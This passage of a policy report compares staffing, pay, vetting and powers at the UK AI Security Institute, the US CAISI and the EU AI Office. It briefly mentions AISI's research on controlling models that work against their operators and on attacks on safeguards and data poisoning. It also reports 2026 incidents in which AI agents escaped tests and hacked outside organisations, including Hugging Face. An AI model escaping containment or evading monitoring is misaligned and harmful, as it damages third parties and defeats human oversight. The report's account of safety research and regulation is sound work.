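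**Vetting.** The red-team recruits had to pass a criminal record check and the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, the basic check for government staff. AISI also requires national security vetting for some jobs, but not all. The two lower levels of this vetting, the Counter Terrorist Check and Security Clearance, usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain. Developed Vetting, for the most sensitive work, usually requires ten or more.

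These rules limit the effect of the generous policy on nationality. A researcher who moves from California can get a visa and start work, but will not usually be eligible for even a Counter Terrorist Check for two years. In its red-team advert, AISI expressed a "strong preference" for candidates eligible for that check, so a newcomer could apply but would probably be at a disadvantage. Most foreign recruits on a short stay could never qualify for Developed Vetting. AISI avoids some of these problems by recruiting from the British intelligence agencies as well as from companies and universities, so the staff who know the most about models will often not be the ones with the best access to secrets.

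**Location.** The jobs are in London, though some staff can work from government offices in six other British cities. In May 2024, the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) announced a San Francisco office to recruit American talent and work more closely with the US institute. The September 2026 red-team advert does not offer San Francisco as a location and allows only occasional remote work from abroad.

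People can also work for AISI as secondees or consultants, without becoming permanent civil servants. This is useful for academics who want to keep a university post and for small specialist organisations that cannot manage without a staff member permanently. Secondees' and consultants' benefits may differ from those of AISI's own employees. In 2024 AISI agreed with Canada to create ways for the two countries' institutes to lend each other staff.

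The 2023 taskforce told recruits that the standard business appointment rules would apply when their term ended. These rules can delay or restrict a former official's move to a company with an interest in their government work. Such companies could include most of a technical researcher's obvious next employers, so the rules may deter some candidates from applying.

### The first team

When Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the science department had one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar. Rajkumar had paused his PhD that April to join, after the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, recruited him. Hogarth had about twenty weeks to build a research team that could show results to world leaders at Bletchley Park.

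He measured progress by the team's combined years of experience at the frontier of AI, a crude figure that he published regularly. Rajkumar had three years. After eleven weeks the total had passed 50 years, with recruits from DeepMind, Microsoft and several non-profits. At the end of October the Frontier AI Taskforce reported 150 years and said it had tripled the team's capacity in seven weeks.

A normal recruitment round would have been too slow, so the taskforce brought in some people part-time and borrowed others. Yarin Gal became research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic, helped plan the research in the months before the summit. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, who had founded the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, came on secondment to design tests of AI's social effects. By late October the taskforce also had eleven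 partner organisations, including the testing group ARC Evals and the security firm Trail of Bits, so it could use specialists it did not employ.

The taskforce advertised in a fairly improvised way, with an online form for expressions of interest and posts on LinkedIn. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* described two of the vacancies that October, one for a senior research engineer who knew how to train and evaluate current models and one for a senior software engineer to build tools where no suitable ones were on sale. On a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, Hogarth discovered that AI researchers had been privately urging their friends to join, though he had not asked them to.

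The Frontier AI Taskforce said in its second progress report that its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government. Salaries had risen sharply, and researchers also valued the prestige of the big companies and the chance to learn there. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," Hogarth wrote. The mission then was to build the first team in any G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models. This was a good pitch in 2023, partly because it was new. A recruit today would join an established institute and could do similar work at several others.

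The report also announced two well-known recruits. Jade Leung came from OpenAI, where she had led work on the governance of very advanced AI, and Rumman Chowdhury came from Humane Intelligence, a non-profit she had co-founded to test AI systems for social harms. Chowdhury's arrangement ended in early 2024, when the taskforce, by then the AI Safety Institute, said it would find other ways to work with her, partly so she could concentrate on her other projects. Krueger returned to academia at the same time. Growth had slowed by then, with the team's total experience rising only from 150 to 168 years between November and January.

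The next hires suggest that the institute was moving from borrowing academics to employing full-time research leaders. In February 2024 Geoffrey Irving joined as a research director. He had worked at Google Brain and OpenAI before becoming a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024). Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor, also became a research director. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, and Leung was its chief technology officer.

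### How many people work there?

According to its *About* page, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had more than 100 technical staff by June 2026, so its technical team had more than tripled in two years. The page also mentions policy, operations and strategy teams but doesn't give their size.

AISI's figure of over 100 technical staff does not quite fit the *New York Times* figure from May of roughly 100 employees in all, since AISI also has several other teams. The most likely explanation is that the reporters were given the technical figure, or rounded it, and took it for the whole organisation. Some of the technical staff may also be secondees or contractors, whom AISI would not count as employees. AISI's figure is the better one to use because it comes from the institute itself and specifies whom it counts.

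AISI intends to keep growing. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported an additional £120 million for it in October 2026. The AI Security Institute job board listed only eight openings that month, at least four of them general expressions of interest. One such listing can lead to several hires, so the low number does not show that recruitment has stalled, but the board gives little indication of how AISI will spend the new money.

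### Why people take the pay cut

AISI can give researchers access to competing companies' models before release, which no single company can do. A safety researcher at Anthropic mostly studies Claude, while AISI's misuse red team can compare how safeguards fail at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AISI's staff also have plenty of computing power and don't have to worry about a product launch.

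AISI's researchers can also publish. The red team's papers cover subjects including automated attacks on safeguards, the poisoning of training data and the misuse of AI agents. This lets researchers keep up the publication record that universities and companies will look at later. But AISI keeps much of its work private, and a result that would help an attacker may never be published under the name of the researcher who found it.

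Irving's *Why I joined AISI* is the most detailed account from anyone who moved into government from machine learning. He wrote that people often asked why he had taken a government job after ten years in the field, usually because they were considering something similar. He argued that coordination is important and under-resourced. He had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, so he was well placed to judge what another safety researcher at a company would add.

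The job also let Irving start new projects. In *Reflections on AISI*, he recalls that shortly after arriving he set up a team to work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe. The team later split into several. When AISI began studying "control", meaning ways to contain a model that might be working against its operators, no developer had such defences in place, so the researchers had to simulate them and then attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitoring systems of this kind. A government team could begin this work without first persuading a product division that it was necessary, though a company might also have funded it.

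Influence is probably the hardest attraction for companies to match and the most exposed to politics. In its September 2026 advert, AISI promised the chance to work with the prime minister's AI adviser. The adviser, Leung, was due to leave that role at the end of the month, when applications closed.

The smaller benefits include five days a year for learning, money for conferences and at least 25 days of annual leave. These are unlikely to persuade anyone to give up millions of dollars.

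### Who has left, and where they went

AISI does not publish a staff turnover rate on its careers or *About* pages. The nearest official figures cover its former parent department. Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology* records about 100 people joining the department's payroll in 2023–24 and about 30 leaving, which is a low rate of departure for a department that had roughly 1,500 staff in 2023. These figures are a poor guide to turnover at AISI because they exclude anyone not on the payroll, and because few of the department's other officials had an AI company trying to hire them.

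Turnover among AISI's leaders has been high. Rajkumar announced in August 2024 that he was leaving the civil service, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). AISI still listed Irving as its chief scientist in June 2026, but its careers page now calls him the former chief scientist and Gal the former research director. The page does not give either man's next job, though Gal had kept his Oxford post while he worked at AISI.

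Leung left more gradually. In August 2025 she became the prime minister's AI adviser and began dividing her time between Downing Street and AISI, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She remains AISI's vice-chair, and the Cabinet Office said she would also take a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. It promised a new adviser for the prime minister but did not name a new chief technology officer for AISI.

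By late 2026, three of the four people who led AISI's research in 2024 had left those jobs. Summerfield was still a research director in June. By October, AISI was advertising for expressions of interest in a research director's post, perhaps to replace someone or to add another director.

The directors have changed as often. Ollie Ilott, who had run the civil service side since 2023, moved to a more senior job in the same department in 2025. His replacement, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ. In *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, Transformer expected the appointment to strengthen AISI's links with the intelligence agencies. According to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026), Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026 and Henry de Zoete replaced him as director, with Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer. AISI has since described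 de Zoete and Burnikell as its "directors".

Neither man was new to the institute. De Zoete, who had also founded a technology company, was the prime minister's AI adviser until July 2024 and led the institute's setup, according to the Oxford Martin School's profile *Henry de Zoete*. Burnikell's appointment was an internal promotion, although UKTN presented him as an outsider joining from the science department. His government biography, *Nate Burnikell*, shows that he was head of safety in the original taskforce and later deputy director of AISI's research unit, where he led the technical teams. Their appointments give AISI some continuity, although both men have worked more in government and business than in AI research.

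AISI changed both its director and its department in the summer of 2026, which may have delayed its response to Parliament. The Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked in July to meet AISI, and complained to de Zoete on 7 September that it had only just received a reply, which offered a date when MPs would be away.

Every leaver whose destination is known went to a university, another part of government or a non-profit, and none went to an AI company. This slightly eases the fear that AISI trains people at public expense for the firms it tests. But the count covers only a handful of senior people and doesn't include where Irving and Rajkumar went. Companies could most easily hire away the engineers at Levels 4 and 5, and there is no comparable record of where they go.

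## How does the United States hire AI researchers into government?

CAISI's researchers can earn up to $197,200 a year in 2026, which is close to AISI's top salary of £145,000. Britain offers that salary by adding an allowance to ordinary civil service pay. The United States has loosened its rules for choosing technical staff but has mostly kept its cap on their pay.

### The ordinary system

Most white-collar federal employees are paid on the General Schedule, a pay table with 15 grades of ten steps each. Staff move up the steps mainly through length of service and up the grades through promotion. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, publishes the rates. The government raises the national rate by a percentage that depends on local wages. In 2026 this ranges from 17.06% to 46.34%, according to OPM's *January 2026 Pay Schedules* (2026).

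Base pay plus the local addition cannot exceed $197,200, the rate for level IV of the Executive Schedule, which is the pay scale for the government's most senior officials. In OPM's *Salary Table 2026-DCB* (2026), which covers the Washington area, an employee in the top grade, GS-15, starts at $169,279 and reaches the limit at step 6, so steps 7 to 10 bring no raise. Without the limit, an employee at step 10 would earn about $220,000 in Washington and $240,000 in San Francisco, where the local addition is highest. The limit therefore reduces pay most in San Francisco, which is also where CAISI's competitors for talent are.

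Federal hiring rules are also slow. For an ordinary "competitive service" job, the agency rates applicants against set criteria and ranks them, and managers choose from the top of the list. Eligible veterans get preference in the ranking. According to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, the rules were meant to stop officials from hiring their friends but now mainly delay hiring. The institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, also blames strong job protections, which make managers reluctant to hire anyone they might later want to dismiss.

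Ranking applicants is especially hard for a job like testing frontier models, because a personnel officer who scores application forms may be unable to tell an excellent machine-learning researcher from an average one.

### Direct hire

Direct-hire authority allows an agency to skip rating and ranking applicants. OPM's *Direct Hire Authority* lists two grounds for it, a "severe shortage of candidates" and a "critical hiring need". Under OPM regulations, a severe shortage means an agency has struggled to find people with the right skills despite extensive recruitment. An agency can apply to OPM for the authority, or OPM can grant it to one agency or all agencies without a request.

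The agency still advertises the job, but a manager can then choose any applicant who meets the minimum requirements. Veterans' preference does not apply, though OPM says agencies should hire qualified veterans as they find them, just as they would other qualified applicants.

OPM has authorised direct hire for AI jobs more than once. In December 2023 it did so for posts that supported President Biden's AI order, according to OPM's *Government-wide Hiring Authorities for Advancing Federal Government Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. In September 2024 it extended a broader authority for science, technology and cybersecurity jobs, Government Executive's *Expedited STEM and cybersecurity hiring authority extended* (2024) reports. Both authorities run to the end of 2028, although OPM can end the AI one sooner. Under another OPM rule, the heads of some agencies can also declare a shortage of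 IT specialists, provided they keep the evidence on file. This may be one reason CAISI's official title for an AI researcher is "IT Specialist (AI)", which appears in NIST's December 2025 notice *Apply on USAJobs*.

Direct hire helps only after someone good has applied. The America First Policy Institute considers attracting suitable candidates the harder problem.

### NIST's pay bands

CAISI's technical staff are on NIST's own pay-for-performance system instead of the General Schedule. It groups the 15 grades into five broad bands for each type of career. Scientists and engineers are on the "ZP" path, and CAISI's recent research jobs have been in its top two bands. These are the 2026 salaries for staff who do not supervise others, from NIST (2026) for Washington and NIST (2026) for San Francisco:

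| Band | Equivalent grades | Washington | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZP-III | GS-11 and GS-12 | $85,447–$133,142 | $93,358–$145,468 |
| ZP-IV | GS-13 and GS-14 | $121,785–$187,093 | $133,060–$197,200 |
| ZP-V | GS-15 | $169,279–$197,200 | $184,950–$197,200 |

The wide bands let NIST raise a good engineer's pay substantially without a promotion. In Washington, an engineer in ZP-IV can gain about $65,000 before reaching the top of the band. On the General Schedule, the same raise would require a promotion from GS-13 to GS-14 and then several years of step increases.

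However, NIST's pay bands have the same ceiling as the General Schedule, which removes much of their benefit in San Francisco. ZP-V there spans only $12,250. A researcher at the top of ZP-IV already earns as much as anyone in ZP-V, so a promotion would add responsibility without raising pay.

### Paying above the ceiling

The government has several ways to pay a researcher more than $197,200, but none comes close to what AI companies pay. The America First Policy Institute puts median pay for software engineers in the AI industry at more than $500,000.

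The most straightforward option is a senior-level or senior scientific post, a category for specialists whose work ranks above GS-15 but who don't run a large organisation. According to OPM, these posts pay from $151,661 to $209,600, or up to $228,000 if the agency has a certified system for judging performance. They carry no locality pay, so the maximum is the same in San Francisco as in a small town. The top salary is $30,800 above the ordinary ceiling. At agencies with a certified system, total pay including bonuses can reach $292,300, the vice president's official salary. The think tank IFP says CAISI will need posts like these for its senior researchers and team leaders to compete with industry.

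IFP also suggests the **excepted service**, which covers federal jobs outside the competitive hiring rules. An agency can use it to approach a particular person and hire them without the usual competition. What the agency can pay depends on the specific authority it uses. In 2023 OPM allowed temporary excepted appointments for people working on Biden's AI order, but Trump has since rescinded the order, so that authority is probably no longer available.

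**Critical-position pay** is for exceptional people. According to OPM's *Critical Position Pay*, the job must require extremely high expertise and be critical to an important part of the agency's mission, and the agency can pay only as much extra as it needs to recruit or keep the person. OPM must consult the White House budget office before approving it. No more than 800 positions across the government can have it at once.

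Until new rules took effect on 26 August 2026, critical-position pay was usually capped at $228,000, the level II rate. Agencies could pay up to level I, now $253,100, in what OPM called "exceptional circumstances". In *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority*, OPM's director, Kupor (2026), said the new rules would remove barriers the law does not require, and encouraged agencies to make full use of the authority. The law still generally requires the president's approval for pay above level I, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 5, §5377*. Level I pay is about half the industry median.

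A limit on total pay also restricts bonuses. An agency can offer up to 25% of salary, or 50% with OPM's approval, but the America First Policy Institute notes that total pay for General Schedule staff cannot exceed level I. Someone on $197,200 with a 25% bonus would receive $246,500, so OPM's approval for a larger bonus could add only $6,600 before reaching the cap.

The think tank wants Congress to create a category of "Highly Qualified AI Experts". An agency could hire up to 20 of them outside the normal rules on recruitment and pay, as the Pentagon already can for a limited number of specialists. This would suit CAISI well because 20 people would be a large share of its technical staff, though CAISI would still need the money to pay them.

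CAISI's recent job adverts have offered lower pay. The research scientist job advertised in December 2025 and the job described below both had a maximum salary equal to the ordinary pay ceiling for the year they were advertised.

### Applying for a job at CAISI

In February 2026 CAISI advertised for a Member of Technical Staff, a job title that several AI companies also use. The recruit would join its Frontier Assessment team, which tests American and foreign models, tracks AI progress and briefs officials. The salary was $121,785 to $197,200, and applications were open from 3 to 23 February, according to a copy of NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026).

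An applicant starts on USAJOBS, the federal recruitment site, with a résumé of at most two pages. NIST ignores anything beyond that. The résumé must also list the months and hours worked in each job, which leaves an experienced researcher little room for publications. A cover letter is optional. The applicant must also choose at least one "eligibility" on the form, the basis on which they want NIST to consider them. Anyone who misses this step is eliminated, regardless of their qualifications.

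NIST judges applicants for this job on experience alone, so a doctorate does not count. ZP-IV requires a year of relevant work at a level equivalent to GS-12, including AI research or software engineering. ZP-V requires a year at the GS-14 level, with experience designing research or systems and leading technical teams. Unpaid work also counts. The experience-only rule favors self-taught engineers over recent PhD graduates, but it does not apply to every CAISI job. For a computer scientist on the Partnerships team, NIST would accept a doctorate or three years of graduate study in place of experience.

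Because the job is officially an IT post, applicants must also show general competencies: attention to detail, customer service, oral communication and problem solving. Researchers from AI companies might leave customer service out of their applications because they don't think to mention it.

NIST asks applicants four narrative questions. The answers are optional and unscored, but applicants have to certify that they wrote them without a consultant or a language model.

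NIST then passes everyone who meets the minimum requirements to the hiring manager. Under direct hire, the only applicants who can receive priority are well-qualified federal employees who have lost their jobs.

Successful applicants must pass a drug test and may face random tests later. Men born after 1959 must have registered for Selective Service, the system for a possible military draft. Recruits file a confidential financial disclosure form within 30 days of starting and again every year.

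For people from AI companies, the financial rules behind that form may matter more than the salary. The America First Policy Institute says many are reluctant to join the government because they would have to sell most of their shares in private technology companies. Federal conflict-of-interest rules restrict officials' work on matters that affect their own investments. An official with a few shares in an AI company could sometimes stand aside from a decision, but that would be hard for a CAISI tester whose job is to test those companies' models. Shares in private companies can also be difficult to sell at a fair price.

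NIST may give a new recruit a one-year trial period. The job ends after that year unless officials certify in writing that keeping the recruit "advances the public interest". They can consider the recruit's performance and conduct, as well as the agency's needs and the efficiency of the government. A good researcher could therefore lose the job because priorities had changed, or because nobody signed the certificate in time.

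Those who stay can have their appointment extended to a total of four years without competing again. That is long enough to build a set of tests and use it on several generations of models. But the term is still fixed, and a candidate with a permanent job elsewhere will weigh that along with the trial year.

Some CAISI jobs have stricter requirements. A cyber post advertised the same month required a current top-secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence, according to NIST. This favours people who already work for the government or its contractors, since engineers at AI companies seldom have such a clearance. NIST's notice for a CAISI research scientist post also required US citizenship, whereas AISI can hire technical staff of almost any nationality. Many foreign researchers at American AI companies would therefore be eligible to test models for AISI but not for CAISI.

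### Borrowed staff

CAISI can also work with people it does not employ. NIST's recruiting page for CAISI lists guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits alongside ordinary jobs.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies temporarily take staff from universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres. The agency and the home institution can share the cost, and the researcher can return to the old job afterwards. This might attract professors who would not resign a university post for a government salary. But the scheme does not cover people from AI companies, who have much of the knowledge CAISI needs. The Pentagon has had a separate exchange programme for private-sector staff since 2017, and the America First Policy Institute wants it extended to AI jobs across the government.

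CAISI can also borrow federal employees on a "non-reimbursable detail", which means their home agency continues to pay them. This could be a good way to find a biologist or a cyber-attack specialist, but the home agency loses that person and may want them back in a crisis. IFP regards details and staff loans from universities as stopgaps that could not staff even a minimal version of CAISI.

NIST can hire outside experts by the day. At the GS-15 level it pays $484.48 to $629.84 a day, according to NIST's *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages* (2026), and it normally starts at the bottom of the range. That starting rate is about a quarter of what an engineer on $500,000 a year earns per working day (about $1,900). NIST can pay more if it has documents showing what the person earns privately.

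In December 2025 OPM launched the US Tech Force, a fellowship that plans to place cohorts of 1,000 technologists in federal agencies for one or two years. It received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, according to the America First Policy Institute. That number is encouraging, but expressing interest doesn't commit anyone to taking a job at a federal salary, and few of those people are likely to be experts in frontier models. Agencies also pay the fellows' salaries, so CAISI could take on only as many as its budget allowed. The think tank also proposes a part-time reserve, whose members could work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. This would reach people who will not leave their companies, but an OpenAI engineer could hardly test Anthropic's unreleased models.

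The EPIC Act, which members introduced in the last Congress and again in this one, would create a NIST Foundation. Companies and philanthropies could support parts of NIST, including CAISI, through this non-profit. IFP suggests that it could fund large fellowship programmes, which need more flexibility than annual government budgets allow. One risk is that AI companies might end up paying for the people who test their models.

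### Tours of duty

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the House science committee in July 2026 that it was hard to recruit people into government, especially experts who could easily earn more in industry. He wanted CAISI to be able to attract very talented people for short "tours of duty", according to FedScoop.

A researcher who would refuse a 20-year career in government may agree to two years, because the loss of income has an end date. Short appointments also bring in people who know how AI companies currently train and test their models, knowledge that goes out of date quickly. CAISI already uses four-year appointments. Lifelong service has not worked well for technology staffing. In 2018 the government had four times as many technology specialists over 60 as under 30, according to the America First Policy Institute.

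The objection to short tours is that people take what they have learned with them when they leave. Some of this knowledge is hard to write down. IFP explains that testers have to experiment with the software around a model to find out the most it can do. They also have to read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check whether it really solved a problem, found the answer by trying every possibility, or failed because the question was faulty. People get better with practice at this work and at knowing whom to call at each company and intelligence agency.

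If CAISI's technical staff stay for two years on average, it has to replace half of them every year, and each recruit spends half of the tour in a trial period. If they stay for four years, it has to replace a quarter of them each year.

Good software can preserve some of the knowledge of departing staff. IFP expects many evaluations to run for years before they need major updates. That seems optimistic for tests of models that improve every few months, but even an outdated test gives new staff something to start from. Britain's Vaccine Taskforce also managed with temporary experts, who worked alongside permanent civil servants familiar with government. CAISI would probably need a similar core of long-serving staff to maintain the tests and train each new group. Kratsios's proposal is compatible with that, but the core would have to be in place before the temporary staff arrived.

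### How many people work at CAISI?

CAISI's size is hard to establish. NIST describes it as a "startup within government" on its recruiting page but gives no staff numbers there. CAISI had about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, and IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000. That suggests a rough upper limit of perhaps 40 people, if CAISI spent nothing on computing or contractors. The number of paid staff is probably lower, though borrowed staff could add to the total. AISI, by comparison, has more than 100 technical staff.

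It is also unclear how many staff the institute has lost. The Trump administration's federal job cuts of early 2025 began with probationary employees, who had joined recently and had little protection against dismissal. The institute was then little more than a year old, so many of its staff would have been in this group. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the center had "experienced departures", without saying how many or when.

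CAISI was recruiting again between December 2025 and February 2026, when it advertised for a Member of Technical Staff, a cyber specialist and a research scientist to measure AI systems in real use. It is unclear from the adverts whether these were new positions or replacements, or whether CAISI filled them.

### Three heads in 2026

Leadership turnover is much better documented. Collin Burns became director in April 2026 and was out of the job within days. The White House had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk. The administration and Anthropic had clashed over the Pentagon's use of the company's models, and in June the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026).

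If the Post's account is right, the episode will make it harder to recruit for jobs well below director. CAISI needs people who understand how companies build frontier models, and most of them learned it at a handful of firms. A government may reasonably worry that a former employee will favour an old employer, but it can manage that risk with ordinary tools, such as financial disclosure and keeping the person away from that company's models. Other candidates may conclude from Burns's removal that a past job could end their government career if the White House fell out with their former employer.

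Chris Fall, who took over about a week later, was a much safer choice. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and spent three years at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). He had most recently advised the deputy commerce secretary. The Commerce Department confirmed on 20 July that he was resigning, and Financial Express reported that it gave no reason. An official told reporters that everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary. If so, the government had no long-term director in mind when it filled the post in April.

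Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting head of CAISI. ANSI's *Senate Confirms Arvind Raman as NIST Director* (2026) reports that he had been dean of engineering at Purdue University and that the Senate had confirmed him only in May to the NIST post, his first federal job. He is an experienced scientist and manager, but CAISI is a small part of the agency he runs. When Fall left, Raman had already spent several weeks looking at candidates for the permanent post, and Bennet reported that the Commerce Department expected to name someone "in the coming weeks". On 8 November, more than three months later, ABC News reported that Raman was still acting director.

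## How do the EU and other governments staff and empower their bodies?

The European Union's AI Office can demand access to a company's model, and the company can be fined if it refuses. Neither AISI nor CAISI has that power. But the Office hires researchers under ordinary EU staff rules, which offer no equivalent of AISI's technical allowance, and two of its most important technical posts stayed empty for well over a year.

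The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office by decision on 24 January 2024, according to the OECD. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, came into force that August. The Office is a directorate inside DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital department, so the Commission takes the formal decisions. The Office encourages AI development in Europe and represents the Commission in international talks. Only one of its six units, A3, oversees the safety of the most advanced models, so that unit, rather than the whole Office, is the closest European equivalent of AISI.

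### Powers over developers

The AI Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons, cyber-attacks, mass manipulation and loss of control over the model. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

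During the year in between, the Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with companies about how they assessed and reduced risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says these talks remain the Office's first choice. If they fail, the Commission can now take further action.

The European Commission can start by asking for documents. A formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

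The European Commission's rules on access are unusually strong. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can set minimum connection speeds, so a company could not comply by offering a version too slow to test. It can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the evaluators did, to keep the test questions secret.

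The European Commission can require a developer to reduce a model's risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In an emergency, it can act before opening a formal case, and can keep a model off the European market based on a preliminary finding that the developer broke the law.

Fines for general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. The Act's 7% maximum applies to prohibited practices, such as social scoring. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the model developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can also see the evidence, with some protection for other companies' secrets. Because of these safeguards, the Office needs lawyers as well as people who can test models.

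### What the Commission has used so far

The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is more likely, since Mätzler's firm represents model developers and 29 August was a Saturday.

One set of requests covered safety and security. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed that they included leading developers. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she told reporters that the Commission had asked how companies used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models after release. The Act requires both. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published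 detailed summaries of their training data nor joined the informal talks.

The Commission's next questions concerned the AI agents that had escaped from tests that summer and hacked outside organisations. Virkkunen said the Commission sent them to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, what the companies had changed, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

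Companies have to report such incidents and had done so, but Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies did not always know what their agents were doing, which limits the usefulness of a legal duty to report.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Its powers to evaluate, restrict and fine are in force, but there is no public sign that it has used any of them against a model developer.

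A case over the escapes would also test a gap in the law. The Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release, which is when the OpenAI models broke into the developer platform Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incident as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but it is uncertain whether a court would accept that argument. Europe's legal powers are currently least certain before release, when AISI and CAISI do some of their most useful work with only voluntary agreements.

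Opinions differ on how quickly the Commission should escalate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research group that signed a letter urging early use of the powers, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The Commission has reasons for caution, including its small staff, the Trump administration's hostility to European fines on American companies, and the setback it would suffer if it lost its first case.

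### Hiring under EU rules

The Commission employs three main kinds of staff. Permanent officials have careers in the EU civil service. Temporary agents fill vacant posts for a set time or do highly specialised tasks, according to a European Commission vacancy notice (2026). Contract agents add capacity in fields with too few officials. The AI Office has relied on contract agents for its recent technical recruitment.

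In July 2026 the EU AI Office advertised about 40 contract posts for 2027, all for enforcing the AI Act. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) divides them among technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. The technology specialists may design and run model evaluations, investigate possible breaches or follow developments in the industry. The Office sought experts in fields ranging from red-teaming and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) to economics and computer chips.

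Applicants must be EU citizens, so a safety researcher from Canada or India can't apply, though they could apply to AISI. Applicants also need a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second. They must register in a central recruitment database and pass a computer-based multiple-choice test before they can be hired, but they can apply before passing it. When a post becomes free, managers search the database and may then invite the best matches to take the test or attend an interview.

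The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of six years, compared with a maximum of four at CAISI. A researcher with a permanent job would have to give it up for only one guaranteed year. The posts also depend on the EU's 2027 budget, and the Commission reserved the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment.

**Pay.** Technology specialists are in Function Group IV, the highest group for contract agents. Experience determines their starting grade, as the European Defence Agency's *Remuneration* (2025) shows. Fusion for Energy's *Remuneration* (2025) lists the basic salaries from July 2025. Both EU bodies use the common scale.

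| Professional experience | Starting grade | Basic monthly salary | Over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 years | 13 | €4,449 | about €53,400 |
| 5 to 17 years | 14 | €5,034 | about €60,400 |
| 17 years or more | 16 | €6,445 | about €77,300 |

AISI pays researchers at least £65,000, or roughly €75,000. A machine-learning engineer would need 17 years' experience to start in Brussels on about the same basic salary. EU staff pay little tax, and the private recruitment site euemployment.eu estimates that family and expatriation allowances can add from 15% to more than 40% to take-home pay. This narrows the gap considerably for a foreigner with children, but much less for a single Belgian.

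The scale also doesn't offer higher pay for scarce skills. A legal officer and an expert in attacking language models are in the same function group, so if each had ten years' experience, they would start on the same basic salary. Britain solved this problem with its allowance. András Baneth, a specialist in EU staffing, told Transformer that the Commission's rigid scales leave little room to do the same (*Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*).

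The autumn 2025 Transformer article reported that hiring took several months and that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The 2026 call closed on 8 September for posts due to open during 2027, so a successful applicant could wait from four months to more than a year.

Senior jobs have taken longer still to fill. According to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which summarises a Politico report, the safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, so Lucilla Sioli, the head of the whole Office, ran it as well. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety. Applications for a lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and by the end of July 2026 the Commission had appointed the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate.

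Transformer's sources also described informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. The Commission's vacancy notice says it recruits strictly on merit and reserves no posts for any nationality. Baneth thought there was an unwritten political preference, which would be hard to prove but could still slow an appointment.

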